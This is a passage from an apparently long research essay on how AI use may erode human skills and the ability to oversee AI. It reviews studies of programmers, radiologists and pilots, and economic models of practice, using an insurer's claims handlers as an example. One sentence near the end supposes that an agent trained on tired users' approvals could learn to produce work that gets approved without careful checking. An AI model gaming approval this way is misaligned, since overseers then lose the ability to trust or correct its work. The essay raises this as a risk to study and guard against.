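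Deskilling among experienced staff is therefore plausible but not established. If it happens within months, it looks more like staff falling out of the habit than losing knowledge. These studies can't show what happens to someone who hasn't done the work unaided for ten years.

### Learning new work with AI

The evidence on learning is firmer, because Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned people to work with or without AI. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half had a chat assistant that could write the full, correct answer on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding the concepts.

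On average, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.01). The paper describes this as a 17% difference, although it is closer to 15%. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But AI helped people finish, since everyone who had it completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

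The gap was largest on the questions about finding errors. Participants without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which is probably how they learned. This is discouraging for oversight, because finding errors is the programming skill a reviewer most needs.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns:

| How participants used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
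|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then delegated everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

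People who had the AI write the code and then questioned it about the result took less than five minutes longer than those who only delegated, and scored more than twice as high. But only two people did this, and participants chose their own approach. Curious people may both ask more questions and learn more with any tool, so a delegator who copied them might not learn as much.

The experiment measured learning over about an hour, so it can't show whether the gap would persist after six months of using Trio at work. Participants received a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as possible, so they had little reason to learn more than the tasks required. On the other hand, the assistant ran on GPT-4o, which is far weaker than the agents programmers use in 2026. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause a larger loss, because people can get working code without having to think of a good question.

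Never-skilling is a problem for experienced workers too. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of programming experience, and people without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. A claims handler who has dealt with house fires for 20 years is still a beginner when the first claims for home-battery fires arrive. If AI drafts those settlements from the start, the insurer may never have anyone who has worked through one themselves.

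*When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills* (Goel, Martin and Kaffe, 2026) reports a Boston Consulting Group survey of 70 senior executives. Half said they were already seeing deskilling in their organisations, and 53% cited slower development of junior staff. Nearly 90% cited people relying on AI output without challenging it.

These are opinions, and nobody tested the employees. An executive who has read about deskilling may well see it in any poor report. Boston Consulting Group also sells advice on managing staff. Only one in ten of the companies had a company-wide strategy or targeted initiatives against deskilling, which suggests that few have acted on the concern so far.

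### The ability to catch the AI's mistakes

The colonoscopy studies measured how well people work without AI, and Shen and Tamkin measured how much their participants had learned. Few studies directly measure whether long use of AI makes people worse at catching its mistakes. Experiments in radiology come fairly close, although they test people on a limited set of images rather than following them for years.

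Sánchez describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly and very experienced ones 82.3%. When it was wrong, the figures were 19.8% and 45.5%.

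The experts and novices performed almost equally well when the advice was sound, but the experts were more than twice as accurate when it was wrong. An organisation that judges its reviewers by ordinary results could therefore replace experts with novices and see hardly any difference until the AI made a mistake. Expertise gave only partial protection, since even the very experienced radiologists misread most of the images that came with wrong advice. The AI's error rate of 30% was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

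Missing advice can mislead people too. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The readers evidently had the skill to find many of these cancers but used it less when the software was running. Testing them without AI would have led the hospital to overestimate how well they oversaw the software.

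Knowing in general that AI makes mistakes doesn't seem to be enough to keep people from being misled by them. In a trial of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, some received language model suggestions that contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. They reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered suggestions. Every participant had the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped. General training also differs from learning that a particular system misreads handwritten invoices, which a reviewer can act on.

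People and AI together may perform better even if the people become less vigilant. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common, at 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. The trial provides strong evidence that the arrangement worked while it ran, but it measured radiologists and AI together, so it doesn't show how well the same radiologists would read if the AI stopped working, or whether they will still catch its errors in ten years.

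To test for this erosion directly, researchers would plant errors among the AI outputs that the same reviewers check over several years, and compare those reviewers with colleagues who kept doing some of the work by hand. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in its reviewers' catch rate from 75% to 69%, a drop of the same size as the one in Poland, an insurer would need roughly 870 planted errors before the change and as many afterwards. A large team could check that many but a single reviewer could not, so an individual could lose this much ability without anyone being able to prove it.

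## Why a firm may let its experts' skill decline

An insurer that could measure its reviewers' skill perfectly might still decide to let it decline. The argument has four premises:

1. People keep a skill only if they practise it.
2. When AI does the work better or more cheaply, practice costs the firm output.
3. The firm bears that cost now and gets the benefit later, if at all.
4. Part of the benefit goes to the employee, or to whoever employs them next.

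The colonoscopy studies leave some doubt about how quickly experienced people lose a skill, but hardly anyone would expect a skill to last ten years without practice. A numerical example makes the other premises clearer. Suppose a claims handler settles five claims a day by hand to stay in practice. At €40 an hour, each claim costs €20 of the handler's time, compared with €4 for reviewing an AI draft. Over 220 working days, the extra cost is €17,600.

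Suppose also that this year's practice will save €30,000 in three years' time, when the AI fails and a handler has to step in. At a discount rate of 10%, that saving is worth about €22,500 today, which is more than the practice costs. But if 15% of staff leave each year, there is only a 61% chance that the handler will still be there, and the insurer's expected benefit falls to about €13,800. It would then make sense for the insurer to skip the practice, even if another insurer would gain just as much from it.

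### A model of the human fallback

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, turn this argument into a two-period model. The model distinguishes improvements in AI's capability from improvements in its reliability. Capability, α, is the share of a standard workload that the AI completes correctly when it works. Reliability, 1 − π, is the chance that it works at all. A worker's skill, s, is the share of the same workload that they would complete correctly alone. The firm chooses each worker's engagement share, h, and the paper focuses on workers who are less capable than the AI.

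When the AI works, output is

α + δh(s − α)

where δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the worker influences the result. When the AI fails, the worker does the job alone and output is s. If α is 0.9, s is 0.6 and δ is 0.5, fully engaging the worker cuts output from 0.9 to 0.75 whenever the AI works. A firm that cared only about the current period would never do this. With a second period to think about, it might, because practice now means a better fallback later.

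If workers can't leave, the firm picks a target skill and gives each worker just enough practice to reach it. The target can be quite low. It is about 0.25 in one of the paper's illustrations, where the AI has a first-period capability of 0.5 and fails 45% of the time. Workers who start below about 0.22 get full engagement, and those who start above about 0.29 get none. The least skilled get the most practice because they have the most to learn and because improving them adds less to the wage bill, since wages in the model rise faster at the top of the skill range.

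The illustration assumes that the AI will fail 35% of the time in the second period. If the firm expected 30%, the target would fall to about 0.08, and no worker would get any practice, because workers' skill would stay above the target without it. An AI that was more capable in the second period without being more reliable would not change the target, since the firm needs the worker's skill only when the AI isn't working. The numbers are illustrative, and this AI is far less reliable than most firms would accept, but the example shows how sharply a small gain in reliability can reduce the incentive to keep people in practice.

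The result can change when workers are free to move between firms. Singh and colleagues imagine two identical firms that pay the same market wage, so workers choose between them partly by which job will leave them with more valuable skills. A firm may then offer practice to recruit them. It has most reason to offer it to people just below the AI's level, because having them do the work instead of the AI reduces output only slightly, and gaining skill raises their future wages most. Competition can therefore shift practice from the least skilled workers to the most skilled of those the AI outperforms. An insurer whose claims handlers can't easily leave might bring the weakest up to a basic standard, while insurers that compete for staff might give the more interesting claims to handlers just below the AI's level.

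Mobility can also reduce practice overall. If workers choose jobs mainly for other reasons, such as the commute, a firm that offers practice gains few recruits but still loses some of the workers it has trained. Singh and colleagues prove that such a firm invests no more in practice than one whose workers can't leave, and usually less. The economist Gary Becker argued similarly in 1962 that firms in a competitive labour market won't pay for skills that are equally useful elsewhere. Workers could pay for the practice themselves by accepting lower wages, but standard pay scales make that difficult.

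A firm may even profit from the training a rival gives its workers. In an example in the paper, a firm that keeps its workers fully engaged earns 7.465 per worker, while a rival that doesn't engage its own workers at all earns 7.732, because trained workers later move to the rival. The AI in this example fails 72% of the time in the first period, so the example shows that such free-riding is possible, but not that it is likely.

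With mobile workers, a more capable AI increases engagement because workers can learn more from it and the job becomes more attractive. Greater reliability can raise or lower engagement. In another example, engagement peaks when the AI fails about half the time, but this result assumes that people learn best from a mixture of AI successes and failures.

The model leaves out a large part of what reviewers do, which is catching the AI's mistakes. In the model, an engaged worker can only pull the AI's output towards their own lower average. Catching mistakes would give an insurer another reason to preserve skill, although this reason also weakens as the AI error rate, p, falls.

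### The augmentation trap

*The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models one worker over many years instead of two periods. A manager chooses u, how intensively the worker uses AI. The worker's skill, S, gradually moves towards the level that the remaining practice can support, so an expert whose AI use stays at u = 1/3 ends up with two-thirds of their original skill. Part of the AI's benefit is available to any user, and part grows with the user's expertise.

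A simple case shows how a firm can knowingly choose a worse future. Let output be

S + au − 0.15u²

where a is the immediate gain from using AI and the last term represents diminishing returns. An expert without AI has S = 1 and produces 1. Each unit of AI use also costs k/(r + k) in lost future skill, where k is the speed at which skill adjusts and r is the rate at which the decision-maker discounts the future. The best choice is therefore

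u = (a − k/(r + k)) / 0.3

with u kept between 0 and 1. If a is 0.85 and k is 0.3 a year, the answer depends heavily on who decides. A worker planning a ten-year career has r = 0.10, and a manager who expects to stay for three years has r = 0.33.

| | No AI | Worker decides | Manager decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use (u) | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Output at first | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.70 |
| Output in the long run | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
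| Total value to the worker, discounted at 10% | 10.0 | 10.2 | 9.5 |

Even the worker chooses a path that eventually leaves them producing less than they would have without AI. For a little over five years they produce more, and those early gains are worth more to them than the later losses. Caosun and Aral call this steady-state loss.

The manager's choice leads to the augmentation trap, in which the worker eventually has no skill and is worse off overall than if the firm had never adopted AI. The choice isn't a mistake by the manager, since most of the damage appears after the manager has left.

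The paper's own example of the two horizons is milder. The manager sets AI use at 0.26, while the worker would have chosen 0.14, and the worker's skill settles at 0.75 instead of 0.86.

A trap can also arise under a patient manager when the skill has value outside the firm. In Caosun and Aral's example, a software engineer in a city with many employers will resist any workflow that erodes their ability to code, while one in a company town has less reason to object. Singh and colleagues would add that the engineer in the city can leave for a job that offers more practice, so a good labour market may protect skill in a way that the single-worker model leaves out.

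If the AI helps beginners much more than experts, workers' skills can diverge permanently. Beginners rely on it, learn less and then need it more, while experts stay in practice because they use it little. When a worker's skill is close to the level that separates these two paths, a manager who plans slightly less far ahead can turn a future expert into someone who depends entirely on the tool.

Caosun and Aral expect AI use to leave people worse off in some kinds of work, such as entry-level financial analysis, and better off in others, such as experienced doctors' use of diagnostic AI. These examples are illustrative, and nobody has measured which real jobs belong in each group.

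### How much practice keeps skill constant

The model of the human fallback also gives a formula for the amount of engagement that stops skill from declining. In its simplest reading, people gain skill when they deal with AI failures, at a rate φπh, and lose it through disuse, at a rate γ(1 − h). Here φ measures how fast they learn and γ how fast they forget. (In the full model both rates are multiplied by the chance that the AI works and by the gap between the AI and the worker, but these cancel out.) Skill stays constant when

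φπh = γ(1 − h)

which gives

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

If people learn and forget at the same rate (φ = γ), h must be 0.77 when the AI fails 30% of the time and 0.91 when it fails 10% of the time. Preserving the same skill therefore takes more human work when the AI is more reliable, which Bauer calls the "reliability paradox". Bauer estimates the required share at 0.75 for software development and 0.92 for radiology, using the same two failure probabilities but separate learning and forgetting rates for each occupation.

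An insurer that applied this to all its claims would need almost as many people as it would without AI. Working through 91% of 10,000 daily claims by hand, at 30 minutes each, would take 650 people, compared with 715 for all of them.

The result depends heavily on the premise that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. A handler who reads the file, reaches a view and then finds that the AI agrees has presumably learned something. If a correct output teaches k times as much as a failure, the learning rate becomes φh(π + k(1 − π)), and the required share becomes

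h = γ / (φ(π + k(1 − π)) + γ)

The table shows how much this matters when φ = γ.

| AI failure probability (π) | Only failures teach (k = 0) | Correct outputs teach half as much (k = 0.5) | Correct outputs teach equally (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

With k at a half, the required share at π = 10% falls from 0.91 to about 0.65, and further gains in reliability hardly raise it. With k at 1, the paradox disappears. Singh and colleagues consider other ways people might learn and find that the required share still rises with reliability for many of them, but not all. The value of k probably depends on how people check. Someone who clicks "approve" may learn nothing from a correct draft, while someone who has to reconstruct the reasoning may learn nearly as much from it as from a failure. Until researchers measure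 k, the direction of the effect is more believable than any particular figure.

The formula also treats failures as evenly spread across everyone's work. At π = 10%, the insurer has 1,000 claims a day that a person must settle from scratch, which is a full day's work for about 72 people. If it gives all of these claims to one team, that team gets constant practice, however rarely the AI fails. At π = 1%, the team would shrink to about seven people but would still be busy. This arrangement keeps some experts in practice at a much lower cost. But it gives no practice to the reviewers who only check drafts, and a team of seven couldn't take over if the whole system went down.

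### Where the next experts come from

Even if today's experts stay in practice, others must replace them when they retire. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models how each generation learns from the one before it. In the model, each novice works for one expert, absorbs that expert's tacit knowledge and later becomes an expert of the same quality. The best experts matter most for growth because each can train several successors.

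Suppose an excellent claims handler has four juniors, and AI starts doing half of their routine work. The handler now needs only two juniors, and the other two find jobs with a mediocre handler who previously couldn't afford staff. Output rises immediately and all four juniors still have jobs, but the next generation has two excellent handlers and two mediocre ones instead of four excellent ones. In Ide's model, automation can slow growth this way without reducing entry-level employment.

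The juniors would pay to stay with the better teacher, but they have no savings and can't borrow against what they will learn. They can offer only their labour, which automation has made less valuable. Automation can also increase the number of good training positions. If AI saves the excellent handler enough supervision time to run three times as many cases, the handler may need six juniors instead of four. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits a loss of good training positions better than an increase, but notes that there is little direct evidence about who trains whom.

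Catalini and colleagues state this concern more bluntly and call it the "missing junior loop". People learn to verify difficult work by doing a lot of routine work, so firms that automate the routine work also stop producing future verifiers. Existing experts may speed up this loss by turning what they know into training data for AI. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse", but they don't regard the shortage as inevitable because they think simulated practice with AI could shorten the time it takes to become an expert.

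If firms were cutting the jobs in which people learn, young workers would probably be affected first, and American payroll data fit this. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, reports that the gap had been 15% a year earlier, and that experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. Employers seem to have adjusted mainly by hiring fewer people rather than cutting pay.

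The evidence from other countries is less clear. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, but *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Catrinescu also notes that the European Central Bank attributes the weakness in the euro area to a cooling economy, and that the OECD thinks language models have played a limited role in young people's difficulties.

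AI has probably reduced junior hiring in some occupations, at least in the United States, but these figures measure jobs rather than learning. A junior may keep a job approving drafts and learn very little, or lose a place at a leading firm and find a good teacher elsewhere. Juniors could even become a larger share of staff while the work that could make them experts shrinks. This happens when Catrinescu extends the augmentation trap to a whole firm. The junior share rises from 58% to 66% by 2035, because AI lets juniors do work that used to need seniors.

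Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, apply a similar argument to society as a whole. A doctor who works through a difficult diagnosis helps the patient and adds a little to what other doctors know, but has no private reason to value the second benefit. An AI that supplies the diagnosis removes much of the reason for that effort. In the model, if the AI is accurate enough and people reduce their effort sharply enough, general knowledge eventually disappears, even though everyone still gets good personal advice. Limiting the AI's accuracy can then improve long-run welfare, and better ways of pooling what people learn always improve it.

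Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reply that the outcome depends on how sharply people cut their effort, which Acemoglu and colleagues didn't measure. Doctors and lawyers have licences, reputations and liability to think about, so they may keep learning even when AI has the answer. Kallel and El Louadi also object that AI produces general knowledge itself, as AlphaFold did by predicting protein structures. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. In an extension of their model where AI generates new data, some general knowledge survives, but it can still fall a long way unless that data is a perfect substitute for human effort. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, the literary scholar Hollis Robbins points out that the model contains no senior experts who maintain and pass on knowledge for its own sake. Such people could well prevent a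 collapse, but only if firms keep developing them.

### The case for letting some skills lapse

Once a tool is reliable enough, preserving the skill it replaced wastes practice time that people could spend on something else. An insurer, for example, doesn't need staff who can calculate compound interest with log tables. Earlier tools also did less damage than people feared. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. Those students were still taking mathematics lessons, though, so the studies don't show what happens when people stop learning a subject.

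It makes sense for the insurer to let skill lapse when practice costs more than the damage it prevents. Practice costs €17,600 a year for each handler. Suppose each handler looks after 70 claims a day, or 15,400 a year, and a handler who is out of practice does €50 more damage on each claim that the AI can't process. Practice then pays for itself only if the AI fails on more than about 2.3% of claims. At 1%, it would prevent €7,700 of damage, less than half of what it costs. If the €50 includes the harm to customers, even a public-spirited insurer should let the skill lapse at that rate.

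This seems right for many skills, but a firm can't decide from the average failure rate alone. A rate of 1% could mean 100 failed claims every day, which the team of seven could handle, or a complete outage for about two days a year, when the insurer would need 715 people who can settle claims by hand. A second AI system might be a cheaper backup than keeping that many people in practice, provided the two systems don't fail together.

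Somebody also has to check that the AI is still reliable enough. Storms, building materials and policy terms change, and an insurer without any experts could go on believing an estimate of 1% long after it stopped being true. It is therefore safer for an insurer to let most of its staff lose a skill than to let all of them lose it.

The decision is also hard to reverse. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models people who copy whichever of their peers seem to be doing better. If an expert's unaided work is worth 1, a population of experts switches to AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. Once everyone depends on AI, they switch back only when AI-assisted work is worth less than 0.32, at the paper's default learning rate, because anyone who gives up AI starts with almost no skill. If people relearn twice as fast, this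 threshold rises to 0.49. How fast they lost the skill doesn't affect it.

Unlike the people in Lambiotte's model, firms can plan ahead and pay for retraining, so they should find it easier to regain lost skills. But how quickly a skill can be relearned still seems a good guide to whether an insurer can safely give it up. The insurer can let staff forget how to fill in a form that takes a week to learn, but the judgement needed to handle a disputed fire claim may take ten years to rebuild.

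Unfortunately, a firm that follows the formula for the manager's choice will let skills decline most when they take the longest to rebuild. In the formula, the cost of lost skill is k/(r + k), which is lower when skill changes slowly (a small k) because the loss takes longer to arrive. For a worker with a ten-year horizon (r = 0.1), the cost is 0.75 if k is 0.3 but only 0.5 if k is 0.1.

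## Work practices meant to keep people skilled

An insurer that wants its staff to stay good at judging disputed fire claims has to decide how they will practise. The table illustrates six practices for one claims handler. As before, an hour of the handler's time costs €40, and a claim takes 30 minutes to settle by hand and six minutes to review.

| Practice | What it mainly protects | Example | Extra cost |
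|---|---|---|---|
| Working some cases without AI | Fallback skill | One day in ten by hand, 14 claims a day | €4,900 a year |
| Unaided minimum before access to AI | Newcomers' basic knowledge | The first 300 claims by hand | €4,800, once |
| Judgement before seeing the draft | Ability to recognise a wrong draft | Four extra minutes on seven claims a day | €4,100 a year |
| Rotation between doing and checking | Fallback skill and knowledge of the AI's weak points | Turns on the team that settles claims the AI can't process | Little, since someone must do this work anyway |
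| Simulation with feedback | Handling of rare cases | Two days a year on closed or invented claims | €560 a year, plus preparation |
| Periodic unaided tests | Nothing directly, but they reveal losses | 20 claims a year | €400 a year, plus marking |

The amounts of practice are guesses, because nobody has established how much a claims handler needs. The formula for constant skill would give much higher amounts, but its simplest form assumes that people learn only from the AI's failures, so it is a poor basis for a rota.

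### Working without AI, and earning access to it

Settling claims by hand is the most direct way to stay able to do it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unaided work for this reason, and because an organisation may otherwise have nobody left who understands the work well enough to oversee it. The argument is plausible, but it rests mainly on theory and on evidence from other fields.

How much people learn from practice days depends on which cases they get. If the insurer picks cases at random, its handlers may spend those days on simple claims, such as cracked windscreens. In Catrinescu's model, juniors can become experts only through work that the AI doesn't cover, so a firm has to give them some of that work and make them answerable for it. This would also reduce output by less than the table suggests, since the AI couldn't have settled those claims anyway. But the least experienced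 people would then handle the hardest claims, and they would need a lot of supervision. The model also assumes that tacit skill comes from unassisted practice with something at stake, which is reasonable but unproven.

Requiring newcomers to do a minimum amount of work without AI protects them from "never-skilling", or failing to develop skills in the first place. Singh and colleagues list this requirement among the methods institutions use, along with AI-free settings and gradual access to AI. They also report, citing Boston Consulting Group, that Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI.

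The best evidence for requiring a minimum of unaided work before granting AI access comes from education. In an experiment that Singh and colleagues cite, high school students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more problems while they had it, but once the researchers took it away, they scored below classmates who had never used it. Another study they cite found that learners ask for too much help even when they understand the long-term harm, which is a reason to set a rule instead of relying on self-restraint. Neither study shows how much unaided work to require. Trainee endoscopists' detection rates seem to level off after about 300 examinations, but there is no comparable figure for fire claims, so it would make more sense to grant access when a newcomer passes an unaided test than after a fixed number of claims.

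### How pilots stay in practice

Airlines have worried for decades about pilots losing their skills. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) notes in *Flightpath Management* (2022) that pilots on average fly by hand for only a small part of a flight, usually take-off and landing.

US federal regulations require airline pilots to practise in an advanced simulator every 24 months (*Pilots*, in the eCFR, the regulations' online edition). They must fly several manoeuvres by hand, including a departure and arrival on instruments and flight with unreliable airspeed readings, the problem that began the Air France 447 accident. They must also practise recovering from a full stall.

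Regulators offer only guidance on hand flying during real flights. The FAA encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand, at least periodically for the entire departure and arrival, and to leave the decision each time to the captain, who considers the weather, traffic and the crew's experience. It advises against quotas such as ten hours a month unless validated scientific evidence supports them. So even in aviation, regulators don't claim to know how much practice is enough. The European Union's regulator, EASA, also covers the subject in a non-binding bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025).

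When practice is voluntary, pilots may not do it. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of training managers and chief pilots at just over 20 airlines. Respondents said that many airlines discourage or prohibit hand-flying on passenger flights, that less experienced pilots practise less than experienced ones, and that pilots fear the airline's flight-data monitoring will flag their deviations. These are comments from a small survey, but they fit the finding reported in Massy-Beresford and Broderick's *ICAO Study*. A working group sponsored by the International Civil Aviation Organization found that many pilots rely too heavily on automation and lack basic hand-flying skills.

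### What pilots forget

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) is probably the most useful study for overseers of AI. The researchers put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation.

The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, although only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (which shows the pilot what control inputs to make) switched off. They did much worse at the thinking that goes with manual flight. Without the computer that normally handles navigation, only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. When the researchers made the altimeter lag, all 16 noticed something was wrong, but five didn't check the other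 altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning.

Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they infer the decline from pilots' reports of their past training. An older experiment they describe makes this inference more believable. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, stopped their flying for four months and then tested them again. Their hand-eye skills held up well, but their ability to remember procedures, calculate and recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly.

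Hand-eye skills do decline without practice, though. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual approach and found that long-haul pilots, who fly fewer approaches, were less precise than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did. This is compatible with the result of Casner and colleagues, because they counted only large deviations, whereas *Flying the Needles* measured average precision.

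The reassuring part of the aviation evidence is about hand-eye skills, which claims handlers hardly use, so it doesn't help the insurer much. Handlers need to notice that something is odd, work out why and remember what to check next, which are the skills that pilots lost. The comparison is loose, because a handler can stop to look up a policy clause while a pilot has to keep flying the aircraft. It is still a good reason to doubt that a handler with 20 years' experience will have kept these skills after spending the last three approving drafts.

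### Committing to a judgement first

Under a judgement-first protocol, the reviewer records a provisional decision before seeing the AI's. This protects the reviewer's ability to recognise a bad draft, because the reviewer has to think of the relevant policy exception unaided. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the protocol to prevent anchoring, the tendency to agree with a decision one has already seen.

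Anchoring seems to be a real problem. Singh and colleagues cite a study of consultants in which AI raised performance on tasks within its abilities but lowered it on others, because people stuck too closely to its output. The study shows why a remedy is needed but doesn't test this protocol. They also cite a theoretical model by Dai and Singh (2025), in which AI should act as a gatekeeper for low-risk patients and as a second opinion for high-risk ones if doctors are prone to anchoring. By that logic, the insurer should use the protocol for disputed fire claims but not for windscreen claims.

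There is little direct evidence on whether judgement-first work preserves skill over several years. Theory gives good reason to expect some benefit, because people probably learn more from a correct draft if they have already committed to an answer. Shen and Tamkin's results for people who questioned the AI's code weakly support this.

The time an unaided judgement takes depends on how much the insurer asks the handler to decide. A handler can choose whether to pay, refuse or request documents, and give a reason, in four minutes. If the handler has to settle the whole claim first, the AI saves no labour. At seven claims a day, the short version also gives the insurer about 1,500 unaided judgements a year from each handler to compare with the final decisions.

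### Rotation between doing and checking

Rotation can keep people in practice with little extra work if the insurer already needs people to settle claims by hand. If the AI fails on 10% of 10,000 daily claims, about 72 people have to settle those 1,000, while 129 review the other 9,000. If everyone takes turns at both jobs, each person spends more than a third of their time settling claims. They also learn which claims the AI can't handle, which should make them better reviewers.

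Rotation becomes less effective as the AI improves. At a failure rate of 1%, equal turns would give each person only about 11 days of hands-on work a year. A compromise between equal turns and a permanent team of seven would be to keep a few permanent experts and have reviewers join them for a month at a time, long enough to see some claims through to the end. Rotation also takes time for handovers, and people will be slow for the first few days.

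The evidence for rotating staff is indirect and comes from other fields. *Flying the Needles* recommends moving pilots more often between long-haul and short-haul flying, because the short-haul group flew better. However, the study compared existing groups and didn't rotate anyone. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotation both to reduce fatigue and to preserve skill, so in an office, it could make reviewers more alert without doing much for their expertise.

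### Simulation and unaided tests

Simulation lets people practise on cases that are too rare or dangerous to wait for, but they may learn little beyond the exercise itself. In the study by Casner and colleagues, seven of the 16 pilots said their regular training at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings. They handled the failures in the study no better than the other nine, possibly because their training covered only a few familiar failures. The FAA warns that well-known, repetitive exercises may not measure a pilot's true skill, and recommends adding unexpected ones.

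The insurer can give trainees more realistic practice than an airline can. In Halldale's account, simulators are forgiving and can't fully reproduce real weather, fatigue and surprise. A closed claim, however, contains the same photographs, invoices and adjuster's report that the handler would have read at the time. But the feedback from closed claims is less reliable than a simulator's. If the insurer wrongly refused a claim and the homeowner never complained, trainees will learn from the file that the refusal was right. An expert therefore needs to rework the files before trainees use them, which could easily cost more than the trainees' time.

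Unaided tests do little to preserve skill, but they show who needs practice. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) reports that when 30 working airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation, their performance fell below the standard for an airline transport pilot. Their qualifications and jobs were therefore not good evidence of their current skill.

A short test can detect only large losses of skill in one person. If a handler gets 80% of 20 claims right, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points. Pooling results from 143 handlers reduces the margin to less than two points, so the insurer could detect much smaller losses across the workforce. The insurer should also test reviewers with the AI running, using drafts with planted errors, because radiology readers using AI have missed cancers that they could find without it.

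### Interfaces and staffing rules for overseers

Mitchell and colleagues include several of these practices in a broader set of proposals, some of which are for developers of AI agents. An interface could require explicit verification before a consequential step, or prompt the user with the question "what evidence would change your mind?" It could also let users choose whether to see the AI's output. To save users' attention for these moments, developers would define what the agent may do without asking, have software check whatever needs no judgement, and show related actions as one batch.

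The organisation that uses the agent would enforce breaks, split long tasks into shifts, choose overseers with the right expertise and make sure they don't gain from an approval. It would also drop output targets that penalise careful review. Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks and rotation don't depend on the overseer's judgement in the moment, so both should still work when that judgement is failing.

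They also want organisations to monitor the overseers. Warning signs include review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and reviewers who stop asking for information as the stakes rise. Another proposal is to track whether the agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires. Developers may train agents on user approvals, and an agent trained on approvals from tired users could learn to produce work that people approve without checking it carefully.

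Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may game any measure that becomes a target. The pilots' fear of flight-data monitoring also suggests that claims handlers will find reasons not to practise if the insurer counts mistakes on practice claims against them.

The main objection to added friction is that it slows work and people find ways around it. Thirty extra seconds on each of 70 claims adds 35 minutes, a twelfth of the working day. A reviewer can get that time back by entering "pay" as the first judgement on every claim, or by asking another chatbot for an "independent" view. Some Claude Code users already bypass permission prompts in a similar way, and some people in Holstein's experiment copied the AI's answers to earn a bonus. Mitchell and colleagues accept that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance, but they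 don't address workarounds, and they didn't test their proposals. The objection seems decisive against friction on every case, but it is much weaker against a few demanding questions on claims where a mistake would be serious, provided the insurer allows time for them.

Overseers may also put more effort into a role they find worthwhile. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers. Participants often checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's weak points or making sure borderline answers were graded fairly. Some also liked focusing on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, so an interface that keeps people happy won't necessarily direct them to the mistakes.

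### Practising on real patients and customers

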